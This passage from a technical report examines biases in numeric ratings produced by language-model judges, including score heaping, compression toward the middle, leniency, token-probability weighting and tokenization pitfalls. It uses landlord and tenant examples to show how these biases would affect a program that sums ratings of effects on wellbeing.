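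Heaping was associated with lower accuracy, which Sato and colleagues measured as the correlation with human scores. Across models and datasets, the correlation between kurtosis and accuracy was -0.60 on both translation and grammar. The tuned models still usually rated better than the untuned ones, and on translation their accuracy was higher in 24 of 28 comparisons. The four exceptions were all Gemma, on the language pairs where its scores were most concentrated. On English to German, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.08 but raised Mistral's from 0.11 to 0.20. Mistral's scores also clustered heavily, so the benefits of tuning can outweigh the harm from clustering.

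### Attempts to reduce heaping

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the tuned models, using the English-to-German translations and one set of English grammar corrections. The first, raising the temperature, reduced the clustering by spreading the answers over more numbers, but accuracy was highest at the models' default temperatures.

The second was calibration, which gives less weight to scores that the model overuses. Each of the ten scores drawn for a case gets a weight proportional to

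q(y)/p(y)

where q(y) is how often human raters give the score y and p(y) is how often the model does. On translation this lowered kurtosis for every model, but it improved accuracy noticeably only for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.38. On grammar, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.18 to 0.02. The method has an obvious limit: if all ten scores for a case are 8, their weighted average is still 8.

Changing the range worked best. Gemma's accuracy on translation rose from 0.08 to 0.14 with a 1–100 scale, and Llama's accuracy on grammar rose from 0.18 to 0.25 with a 1–5 scale. These results are still poor, and no range was best for every model and task. Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the range with validation data, which means collecting human ratings first.

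Other studies also disagree on the best range. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that scores from 0 to 5 agreed best with human ratings across six benchmarks, and scores from 0 to 10 agreed worst. In Dai and Wang's experiments, 0 to 5 was the worst of five scales at separating correct from incorrect answers, and 0 to 20 was the best. The two studies measured different things, so neither result shows which range suits wellbeing.

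Clearer instructions can also help. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.2 to 95% of answers to one set of mathematics problems, but to only 24% of answers to a set of open-ended requests. Rating an effect on wellbeing is more like judging an answer to an open-ended request, since there is no agreed point at which a life is as good as possible.

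### Why some numbers are more common

Dai and Wang attribute the heaping to round numbers in training text. If "95% sure" appears there far more often than "93% sure", a model will assign 95 a higher probability. As evidence, they show that models which assign more probability to multiples of 5 also answer with them more often. This is weak support, because a model's answers come from those probabilities. A proper test would compare the answers with how often each number occurs in the training text, which Dai and Wang did not measure. Roundness also cannot explain why Claude Haiku used 3.5 and 7.5, or why the grades in CBEVAL peaked at 65 instead of 50.

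Human grading habits are a better explanation for some of these peaks. Reviewers often give a decent product 8 out of 10, and an examiner may first decide whether an essay passes and then give a typical passing or failing grade. The bar exam study describes Haiku's scores as falling into pass and fail groups. A model could learn such habits from reviews and marked work. None of these experiments tested this explanation by comparing models' most frequent scores with people's most frequent scores on the same task.

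A loss of variety during tuning could explain why a model gives one number so often, but not why that number is 8. Training text and grading habits may make certain numbers likely, and tuning may then concentrate the answers on one of them. Sato and colleagues could not trace the effect to particular tuning data or methods because the developers had not fully disclosed them. The models in the study are also several generations old and have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

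### False ties

Heaping can create false ties between acts because it gives different cases the same score. Suppose a landlord uses a model to compare three renovations that affect three tenants, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model always answers with the nearest multiple of 5. Two renovations could then appear tied even if one is slightly better.

| Renovation | Sound scores | Total | Heaped scores | Total |
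|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 72, 72, 72 | 216 | 70, 70, 70 | 210 |
| Kitchens | 73, 73, 68 | 214 | 75, 75, 70 | 220 |
| Carpets | 68, 69, 71 | 208 | 70, 70, 70 | 210 |

The windows are 8 points better than the carpets, but their heaped totals are tied. The kitchens also now rank above the windows, because heaping turns the 1-point difference between 72 and 73 into a 5-point difference.

Each error in this example is at most 2 points, and such errors would tend to cancel across many people with varied scores. They do not cancel when an act affects everyone equally, because every score is then off by the same amount. Real heaps can also be much further apart. Claude Haiku's two main scores differ by 4 points, while other graders' scores on the same scale ranged from 4 to 10, so a slight change in a borderline essay could move its grade by more than half that range.

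The errors may also depend on how a case is written. In Sato and colleagues' study of translation ratings, three of the four models gave the most common score more often when the text was more fluent, though the correlations were modest. If the same happens with wellbeing ratings, a fluent account of an eviction could receive the model's most common score more often than a clumsy account of the same eviction.

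A model's probabilities for each possible score can break some false ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking only the most probable score discards the others. Suppose a model gives an 8 a probability of 0.6 for two different repairs, but puts the remaining 0.4 on 7 for the first and on 9 for the second. Both repairs receive an 8, but their probability-weighted scores are 7.6 and 8.4. If the model puts nearly all its probability on 8 for both repairs, the weighted scores are nearly tied too.

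## Comparisons with human ratings and compression toward the middle

Researchers compare a model's scores with an outside standard, usually the scores people gave to the same cases, because counting the model's scores doesn't show which cases it scored wrongly. Sometimes they know the correct distribution instead. For example, exactly a fifth of any group belongs in its bottom fifth.

If every case has a human score, a researcher can fit a straight line to the pairs:

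model score = a + b × human score

A model that matched people exactly would have a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. Compression lowers the slope. The table shows five invented cases on the tenant scale, where 5 means no effect.

| Landlord's action | Human score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evicts the tenant in winter | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Leaves the heating broken for a week | 3 | 4 | 5 |
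| Replaces a light bulb that still works | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Replaces a faulty washing machine | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Repairs the heating in January | 9 | 7 | 8 |

Both models have a slope of 0.5, so the fitted line halves the differences between cases in the human scores. Model and human scores are equal at a/(1 - b), where a is the intercept and b is the slope. Model A's scores are compressed toward 5, the middle of the scale, while Model B's are compressed toward 7, so Model B rates a pointless light bulb as a benefit.

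Both models' scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, because shifting or stretching scores does not change their correlation. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark student essays, the models differed greatly in severity, but their correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56.

The slope has a weakness too. If the human scores contain random error, some of the highest are high partly by luck, so even a perfect rater's slope falls below 1.

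### Purchase ratings near the middle

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as the customers. Each prompt showed the product and gave a customer's age, income and similar details, and the model replied with a number.

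The models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. The models' occasional 2s and 4s still ranked the products fairly well. The products' average human ratings varied by only about 0.1 around 4.0, so even two halves of the same human panel would not rank them identically. The models reached about 80% of the attainable correlation, as estimated from the agreement between such halves.

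People liked nearly all the products, so these surveys can show whether the models rate popular products too close to the middle, but not whether they would overrate unpopular ones. When the researchers urged the models to use the top of the scale, the distribution of ratings looked more like the human one, but the ranking got worse.

Maier and colleagues then had the models answer in words, with a short statement about whether the customer would buy the product. Software turns the statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. Each point gets a probability based on how similar its reference statement is to the model's statement. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements. They also tried a simpler version, in which a second copy of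 the model converts the statement into a number.

| Form of the answer | Share of attainable correlation, GPT-4o | Similarity to human distribution, GPT-4o | Similarity to human distribution, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 80% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Words, converted by the model | 85% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Words, matched to reference statements | 90% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of people and simulated customers. If 25% of people and 99% of simulated customers answered 3 or lower, and no other gap were larger, the similarity would be 0.26.

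Maier and colleagues conclude that the narrow distributions result from asking for a number, not from a limit of the models. The results support this, but a realistic distribution does not guarantee informative ratings. When the prompt left out the customer's details, the similarity between Gemini's distribution and the human one rose to 0.91, but Gemini's share of the attainable correlation fell from 92% to 50%. It rated nearly everything favourably, as people did, but was much worse at distinguishing between the products.

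For wellbeing, someone would have to write a reference statement for each score, such as "her life would be slightly better", and those statements would determine the spacing of the scale. Embeddings measure similarity of meaning, so equal distances between them don't necessarily represent equal differences in welfare.

### Errors at the ends of the scale

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested models on drawings from the whole score range of the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment. The person taking the test draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a human rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 100 drawings for each score except 0, for which their test set had only 97. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored the drawings, as did several image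 models trained on scored drawings.

GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, compared with 91% for the best trained model. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Errors toward the middle made up 34.0% of its scores, compared with 25.6% for the trained model. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than the trained model's (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). The slope summarises the whole range, so it can look almost normal when the errors are concentrated at the ends.

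Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to give extreme scores, which explains the bottom of the scale better than the top. They point out that GPT-5 could give a 5, since it gave one to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5. A rater who was merely reluctant to give the top score would save it for the best drawings, so GPT-5 either could not tell the 4s from the 5s or applied a different standard. At the bottom of the scale, it gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two that deserved a 1.

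Adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt, five for each score, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. The large gain at the top suggests that an unclear standard caused much of the error there. The researchers also removed the medical vocabulary from the prompt in case it made the model overcautious, but accuracy at the top fell to 5%. GPT-5 made the same kind of errors on 386 drawings from Thailand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid extremes during preference tuning because human raters avoid them, but they did not test this.

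Part of the pattern would appear with any rater that makes mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 5, an error can only lower a 5 and only raise a 0. Suppose a rater with no preference for the middle is equally likely to judge a drawing one point too low, correctly, or one point too high, and records any judgement beyond the scale as the nearest endpoint. Drawings that deserve a 5 then average 4.67, those that deserve a 0 average 0.33, and the slope is about 0.90. The same limits apply to the trained image models, so GPT-5's difference from them is better evidence of compression than its slope alone.

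The limits of a scale also cause ceiling and floor effects, which are merging at its endpoints. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested how personalised AI scenarios affect people's attitudes to policy risks, checked for a ceiling with a Tobit model. This method treats a recorded score as a cut-off version of an unobserved one:

recorded score = min(U, max(L, unobserved score))

where L and U are the lowest and highest scores. In one experiment, the scenarios raised the share of people at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates of their effect were larger than the ordinary ones. The correction depends on an assumption about how the unobserved scores are distributed beyond the endpoint, usually a bell curve. Bond and Lang's objection to that assumption applies here too.

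A simpler way to check whether a scale's endpoint explains a result is to look at cases far from it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how earlier scores affect later ones, did this for a drop in GPT-4.1's scores on a scale with a maximum of 5. Scores away from the maximum still fell by 0.23 points on average, so the maximum could not fully explain the drop.

A model can also create a floor by rarely using the lowest score. In *CoMPASS* (2026), two models judged how far chatbots reinforce users' one-sided attachment to them. One judge rarely gave a 0, and its scores for the control conversations averaged 1.21, against 0.29 for the other judge. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, but the highest chatbot's score was 7.1 times the lowest with one judge and 2.4 times with the other. For two Claude models, subtracting the raised control scores from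 the test scores gave a negative result. A program that measures an act's benefit by subtracting a score for doing nothing could understate the benefit for the same reason.

### Leniency and severity

In the IZA labour economics discussion paper *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. On a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding), the model gave about 60% of them a 3, "meets expectations". The labels do not specify how many executives should meet expectations, so we cannot tell whether this share is wrong.

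A second prompt removed this ambiguity by telling the model to give a 1 to executives in the worst 20% of the group, a 2 to those in the next 20%, and so on. The model gave a 1 to about 0.2% of executives and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated five executives at a time, the share of 1s rose only to 0.8%.

The prompts contained only the names of the executive and the company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Uncertainty could justify giving many 3s, but the average should still have been 3 rather than about 3.6. The ratings were therefore lenient as well as clustered near the middle. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned both tendencies from human writing about performance, since managers show them when rating employees.

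Leniency was stronger in their second experiment, where one copy of GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality and another copy rated them. When applications were rated one at a time on the scale from unsatisfactory to outstanding, the fitted line had a slope of 0.73 and an intercept of 1.54, so the weakest applications got about 2.3 and those at the fourth level about 4.4. Some of the high scores may be deserved, because a model asked to write a poor application may produce a mediocre one. When the scale used the 20% bands and each prompt contained five applications, each score went to about a fifth of the applications.

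Model ratings can also be too low. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, had GPT models read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game and predict how each fan had rated the experience from 0 to 10. The best combination of prompt and model, which used GPT-4.1, gave predictions that were 0.83 points too low on average. Of the predictions that were off by two points or more, 86% were too low.

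GPT-4.1 predicted an average rating of about 9.6 for fans who gave a 10 and 2.0 for fans who gave a 0. Its largest errors were for fans who gave a 6. Those predictions missed by 2.05 points on average and were mostly too low, which placed moderately good experiences closer to bad ones. A straight line therefore describes the predictions poorly, although the endpoints alone would suggest ordinary compression with a slope of about 0.76.

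Hong and colleagues identify two causes. One is a bias that models probably learn from reviews, where complaints usually accompany low scores. The other is that the comments lack information about how much each complaint mattered to the fan. One fan who described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor gave the day an 8, but the model predicted a 4. A prompt with a warning against overweighting isolated complaints reduced the average error from -0.96 to -0.83 and raised the share of predictions within one point from 67% to 69%. The wording of the comment made a much bigger difference. The share within one point was 86% for comments with only positive keywords and 44% for comments with only negative ones.

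### Compression and justified caution

A rater who knows little about a case should score it close to the average for such cases. Rilke and Sliwka show this in a third experiment, which has a known best answer. Workers typed out the text in 100 images, ten on each of ten pages, and got 42.5% right on average. GPT-5-mini estimated a worker's percentage over all ten pages from that worker's result on one random page and the average and spread for all workers.

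The model's estimates rose by 0.525 percentage points for each percentage point in the worker's score on the observed page. A worker who scored 8 out of 10 on that page got an estimate of about 62%, and one who scored 1 out of 10 got about 25%. Estimates should move toward the average in this way, because luck raised some of the high scores and lowered some of the low ones. The model's estimate equaled the observed score at 42.5%, which was the workers' average, and its estimates closely matched the best possible predictions from one page. The slope was similar for people given the same information, but their ratings varied much more. They also added about 10 points when the rating determined the worker's bonus, while the model's ratings did not change.

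When GPT-5-mini rated the same workers on a scale from unsatisfactory to outstanding, it gave 56.5% of them the middle score. When it placed them in 20% bands instead, the excess of middle scores disappeared. The information about each worker was the same both times, so the clustering was an artifact of the vague labels rather than a sign of caution.

Another way to separate the two is to give the model more information and keep the scale fixed. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had models rate right and wrong answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 5. The average ratings for right and wrong answers were 1.59 points apart when the models did not have the correct answer and 3.30 points apart when they did, so much of the apparent compression came from not knowing which answers were right. For wellbeing, a researcher could add details about the tenant's health and finances and see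 whether the scores spread out.

Predictions of life satisfaction probably involve both caution and error. In Powdthavee's study, six models' predictions were 24% to 60% less spread out than people's answers within income groups. The prompt asked for the answer each person "would most likely" give, which discourages unusual answers. If predictions are the best possible estimates, their standard deviation divided by that of the real answers equals the correlation between the two. To meet that standard, GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions, with 40% of the human spread, would need a correlation of 0.40, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's, with 76%, would need 0.76. Gemini's wider spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean its predictions are more accurate.

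Pataranutaporn and colleagues provide clearer evidence of error in older models. Regressions fitted to part of the survey missed people's answers by 1.37 points on average, while the language models missed by 1.57 to 1.80. The models also understated differences between countries. After adjustment for income, health and other circumstances, countries' life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, even though the prompts named the country.

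Yet the same models exaggerated the effects of unemployment and poor health. The newer models in Powdthavee's study predicted that life satisfaction rises by 0.24 to 0.28 points per step on a ten-step income scale, compared with 0.22 in the real answers. A model can thus understate the differences between individuals and overstate those between groups. Some models also exaggerate differences between individual cases. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model rated program code before and after another model had improved it. The gap between its ratings was 2.8 times as large as the gap between a human rater's, though the comparison covered only one person and 20 pairs.

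Before adding up scores, a program could undo compression by subtracting a and dividing by b, which turns Model A's 7 for the heating repair back into a 9. The same correction would make a justifiably cautious estimate worse, raising the worker's 62% back to 80% when 62% is the better guess. A program that adds up expected welfare needs best estimates, so it should not correct for justified caution.

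A researcher can tell caution from compression by averaging the human scores of all the cases a model scored 7. An average near 7 means the model was suitably cautious, while an average near 9 means it compressed the scale. The test cases have to include extreme ones about as often as they occur in ordinary use. The full test set of roughly 12,700 drawings had only 97 that deserved a 0, so a rater who expected such drawings to be rare would look more biased on the balanced set than in ordinary use.

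## Token probabilities and how numbers are split into tokens

A probability-weighted score can separate cases that receive the same printed score. If p(y) is the probability of each allowed score y, the weighted score is

S = Σ y·p(y) / Σ p(y)

Suppose a model rates a landlord's repair and gives 6 a probability of 0.1, 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.3. The probability-weighted average, S, is (0.1 × 6) + (0.6 × 7) + (0.3 × 8) = 7.2, while greedy decoding outputs 7. Dividing by the total probability of the score tokens matters when some probability goes to other tokens, such as a word that begins an explanation. If those tokens took a tenth of the probability and the scores kept their relative probabilities, skipping the division would lower S to about 6.5.

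### Averages compared with most probable scores

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the accuracy of this average (the mean) with that of the most probable score (the mode). GPT-4o and three smaller open models judged pairs of chatbot responses where the better one was already known. In the simplest setup, a model rated each response separately from 1 to 9, and its judgment counted as right if the better response scored higher and half right if the two tied. In other setups, the model scored both responses together or just chose one. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

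When the models rated responses separately and wrote no explanation, switching from the mode to the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one dataset from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's modes tied in 17% of the pairs, and the mean was right in 72% of those; Llama's tied in 35%, and the mean was right in 69% of those. Where the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

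The mean is still needed on a finer scale. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's modes tied in 20% of the pairs, slightly more than on the coarser scale, probably because its ratings heap on multiples of 5. On the other dataset, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each adjacent number only 0.002, so the 19 multiples of 5 held about 68% of the probability.

If a model puts all its probability on one number, the mean and the mode are the same. The models moved closer to this when Wang and colleagues asked them to give a short explanation before the score. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities on the 1–9 scale fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3, and the mean's advantage over the mode fell from 4.0 percentage points to 2.3. For Llama, the advantage fell from 7.1 points to 3.1. These models date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues tried only one way of asking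 for an explanation, so the advantage may be smaller still for current models that reason at length.

The 0.6 is the probability that the model outputs the token "7", not a 60% chance that the repair is worth a 7, so the 7.2 is not an expected benefit. The spread of these probabilities is at best a rough guide to how uncertain a rating should be. Wang and colleagues compared it with how much human raters disagreed about the same responses. For GPT-4o, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and about zero for complexity and verbosity.

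The mean also assumes equal steps on the scale. Suppose a model scores every gain as its square root and gives equal probability to a 1 (a gain of 1) and a 3 (a gain of 9). The mean score is 2, which stands for a gain of 4, but the expected gain is 5. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that uses only the order of the scores. It calculates the probability that a score drawn for one response is higher than a score drawn for the other. This method was almost as accurate as the mean, at 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama. A program that only has to choose the better of two effects could use it, but one that adds up effects on several people needs a number for each.

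### Scores made of several tokens

The formula for S is easy to apply when every score is a single token. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of watermarking in a commercial model, found that "3", "33" and "333" take the same number of tokens in two Claude models, which suggests that these models group digits in threes. The counts come from a tool whose results the provider describes as estimates. If so, the score 100 would be one token for these Claude models and three for Qwen2.5, which uses one token per digit.

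With a model like Qwen, a first token of "1" can be the whole score 1 or the beginning of 10 or 100. Suppose such a model rates the heating repair from 0 to 10, and its first token is "8" with probability 0.3, "9" with 0.4 and "1" with 0.3. If the "1" always continues to 10, the correct weighted score is 9.0, but software that looks only at the first token counts the 10 as a 1 and gets 6.3. The error is largest for the best outcomes. If 10 had a probability of 0.8 and 9 had 0.2, the software would report 2.6 instead of 9.8.

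The correct method multiplies the probabilities along the way:

P(10) = P("1") × P("0" after "1")

P(1) = P("1") × P(end of number after "1")

On a scale from 0 to 100, this means running the model with several different beginnings of the answer, because the calculation requires the probabilities of what would follow a 7 even if the model printed an 8. Eleven runs are enough if the model writes only whole numbers: one for the first digit, nine for what follows each digit from 1 to 9, and one for what follows 10. This is practical with a model on one's own computer, but many commercial services do not let users fix the beginning of the answer and read the probabilities that follow.

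Decimals cause the same problem. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the example of 3.8 in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*. A model may produce it as "3", "." and "8", so a high probability for "3" could mean a score of 3.0 or one close to 4. They instead have the model print only whole numbers from 1 to 5 and use the weighted average as the finer score. They also train the model to bring this average close to scores from human experts. An ordinary chatbot has had no such training, so its 7.2 may be no closer to the truth than 7.

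Some researchers instead average each decimal place separately. *FLEUR* (2024) introduced this method for rating image captions between 0 and 1, and *CAF-Score* (2026) applies it to descriptions of sounds. If p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities of the digit i in the first and second decimal places, the score is

S = Σ i·p₁(i)/10 + Σ i·p₂(i)/100

The method can break ties. *CAF-Score* gives an example in which two descriptions both printed as 0.85 receive 0.876 and 0.851. But the probabilities for the second decimal place depend on which digit the model generated for the first. Suppose a model gives 0.80 a probability of 0.51 and 0.79 a probability of 0.49. The true average is about 0.795. The first place contributes 0.751 and the second, which follows an 8, adds nothing, so the result is lower than either candidate. If the probabilities are swapped, the second digit becomes a 9 and the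 formula gives 0.839, so a slight shift toward the lower score raises the result by almost a tenth of the scale.

Spaces can also lead to errors. Qwen2.5 produces a separate token for the space before a number, so the first token after "Rating:" may be a space instead of a digit. Other models have one token for a digit and another for the same digit with a space attached, and software that looks for only one of them can miss most of the digit's probability.

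There are few direct tests of how tokenization affects ratings. The closest is *Mind the Gap* (2025), which uses multiple-choice questions with letters as answers. It compares tokenizing the space before the letter separately with tokenizing the space and letter together. Tokenizing them together usually improved accuracy, by as much as 11.7 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 72B on one dataset. Tokenization can therefore matter a great deal even when the printed text looks the same, but the letters don't represent quantities, so the result doesn't show whether tokenization would raise or lower a rating.

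Experiments with unusual ranges change too much at once to isolate the effect of tokenization. When Kim and colleagues replaced a scale of 0 to 5 with one of 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5-mini's average score for a set of open-ended requests, converted to a score out of 100, fell from 97.4 to 89.9. The new scores have more digits, but the range is also narrower and more unusual. A cleaner test would keep the model and the scale fixed and force the model to write 10 sometimes as one token and sometimes as two. Tokenization is unlikely to be the whole cause of heaping, since GPT-4o favoured multiples of 5 even though Wang and colleagues could read each score from 1 to 99 as a single token.

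### Small digits in training text

If a model builds a number digit by digit, a preference for certain digits could affect the score. In many collections of real-world numbers, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Benford's law gives the probability of the first digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in a large public collection of training text. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic and number problems, chosen so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. The models produced too many small digits. Mistral-7B, for example, often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, where 10% would have been correct. The preference was stronger in wrong answers, where the first incorrect digit followed Benford's law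 closely.

Shao and colleagues traced the preference mainly to the last layers of the models. When they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, four models produced fewer 1s on all four tasks. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the preference probably explains only a small share of the mistakes. They do not claim to have shown that the training text caused the preference, since that would require training models on different text.

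All of these tasks had a correct numerical answer, and none was a rating. If the same preference governed ratings from 0 to 100, models would tend to give scores in the tens and twenties when a case was hard to judge, but scores in the studies of essay grades and confidence clustered at numbers such as 65, 95 and 100. The numbers that usually follow a request for a rating probably predict a model's scores better than the general frequency of digits does. The arithmetic results still support the broader idea that a model can favour some numbers for reasons unrelated to the question, and that this matters most when the model has little other basis for its answer.

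### Measuring latent number bias with random numbers

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) uses requests for random numbers to measure a model's latent number bias, then corrects its ratings for that bias. An unbiased model would give every number on the scale the same probability. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the request with ChatGPT's help. For each model, they kept the ten versions whose text the model predicted best and averaged its probabilities for each number over them. Using all 100 made little difference.

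The correction for each score y compares the average probability, P_random(y), with the equal share, U(y):

B(y) = log U(y) - log P_random(y)

The software adds λB(y) to the score's logit before the softmax, where λ sets the strength of the correction. This multiplies the score's weight by (U(y)/P_random(y))^λ. The final rating is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the resulting probabilities.

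On a scale from 1 to 5, the equal share is 0.2. If a model asked for random numbers gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and each other number 0.125, the correction at full strength (λ = 1) multiplies the weight of 4 by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and every other weight by 0.2/0.125 = 1.6. The table shows the result for a repair that the model rates mostly as a 4.

| Score | Probability before | Factor | New weight | Probability after |
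|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The weighted score rises from 4.20 to 4.36, and the most probable score changes from 4 to 5. At half strength, 4 and 5 would be equally probable. If the model had instead put 0.999 on 4 and 0.001 on 5, 4 would keep more than 99% of the probability even at full strength. Like the weighted score, the correction therefore has little effect when the model puts almost all the probability on one number.

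Asato and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Prometheus, which was trained specifically for evaluation. The models rated how helpful chatbot responses were, how coherent summaries were, and how similar or related in meaning two sentences were. In one version of the method the request for a random number stood alone, and in the other it followed the instructions for the rating task. The table shows averages over the five models.

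| Rated quality | Range | Rank correlation with people, uncorrected | Plain random numbers | Random numbers after task instructions | Mean squared error, uncorrected and after task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 to 4 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 1.75, 1.69 |
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 2.15, 1.02 |
| Similarity | 0 to 5 | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 3.01, 1.57 |
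| Relatedness | 0 to 5 | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 2.86, 1.21 |

The averages hide large differences between models. On similarity, the version with task instructions raised Llama's correlation from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four models rose only from about 0.75 to 0.78. Mistral hardly changed on any task. The method mostly helped models that had been rating badly. For a program that adds up scores, the last column matters more than the correlations because it measures how far the ratings were from human scores. On three tasks the correction roughly halved the squared error, though Llama accounts for much of that reduction too.

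An older method, contextual calibration, measures the bias by having the model rate a text with no content, such as "N/A". It gave higher average correlations than random numbers on helpfulness and relatedness, but lower on coherence and similarity. It would be risky for wellbeing ratings, because an action with no content should get a 5 on the tenant scale. Treating that 5 as a bias would wrongly push scores away from the neutral point.

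The correction helped least with helpfulness. People gave the top score of 4 most often, but every model except Prometheus gave mostly 3s. The models did not favour 3 in the random-number test, so the correction made 3s even more likely. A model can therefore overuse a number when rating without favouring it when choosing at random. The cause may have been the description of a 3, which said that the response succeeded but "could be slightly more comprehensive", or a tendency to avoid the top score, and the random-number test cannot detect either.

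The bias also changed with the task and the range. When asked for plain random numbers, Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest number, Gemma favoured both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended toward 1. Qwen and Mistral behaved differently on the 1–5 scale than on the scales that started at 0, and putting the task's instructions before the request changed the pattern substantially. A correction based on one measurement therefore can't be reused for every scale. A program that rates wellbeing would need to measure the bias with its own instructions and range, and measure it again whenever either changed.

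It would also need some human ratings, because the researchers chose λ separately for each dataset by comparing corrected scores with human ones. They normally limited λ to 1. Allowing values up to 10 greatly helped Llama on similarity when the requests stood alone, but it lowered the five models' average correlation on coherence from 0.380 to 0.314 when the requests came after the task instructions. The λ that worked best for the cases used to choose it was often wrong for new ones.

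### When the probabilities are missing or come too late

Many commercial services return only the text of an answer, so neither weighted scores nor the correction is possible. Others return part of the probability distribution. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tests models that rate images and text, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens. The study assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from that list. The 20-token limit hardly matters on a scale from 1 to 5, but 20 tokens cannot cover a scale from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues could see only about 88% to 90% of GPT-4o's probability on their 1–99 scale without explanations. Dividing by the visible total makes the probabilities add up to 1, but the average will still be off if the missing scores lie mostly on one side of it.

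The probabilities can also vary between identical requests. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports five runs of the same request to rate a research article, in which the printed score was always 3 but the weighted score ranged from 3.08 to 3.18. Two cases whose weighted scores differ by less than 0.1 may therefore be tied.

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the software has to find the score in a longer text that may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". Wang and colleagues looked for a stated format. If they didn't find it, they used the last position where scores held more than half the probability. If there was no such position, they recorded the lowest score, 1. In a wellbeing program, that rule would record a formatting error as severe harm, so it would be safer to run the prompt again.

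Even when the software reads the right token, the reasoning may already have settled the score. If it ends by calling the repair "a solid 7", the probability of 7 at the next step will be close to 1, however uncertain the outcome was before the model began to write. The full probability of a score y depends on all the reasoning r that the model could have written:

P(y) = Σ P(r) × P(y after r)

If half of a model's possible lines of reasoning lead to a 6 and half to an 8, nearly all the probability in any single run will fall on one of those scores, and only repeated runs will show that the average is 7.

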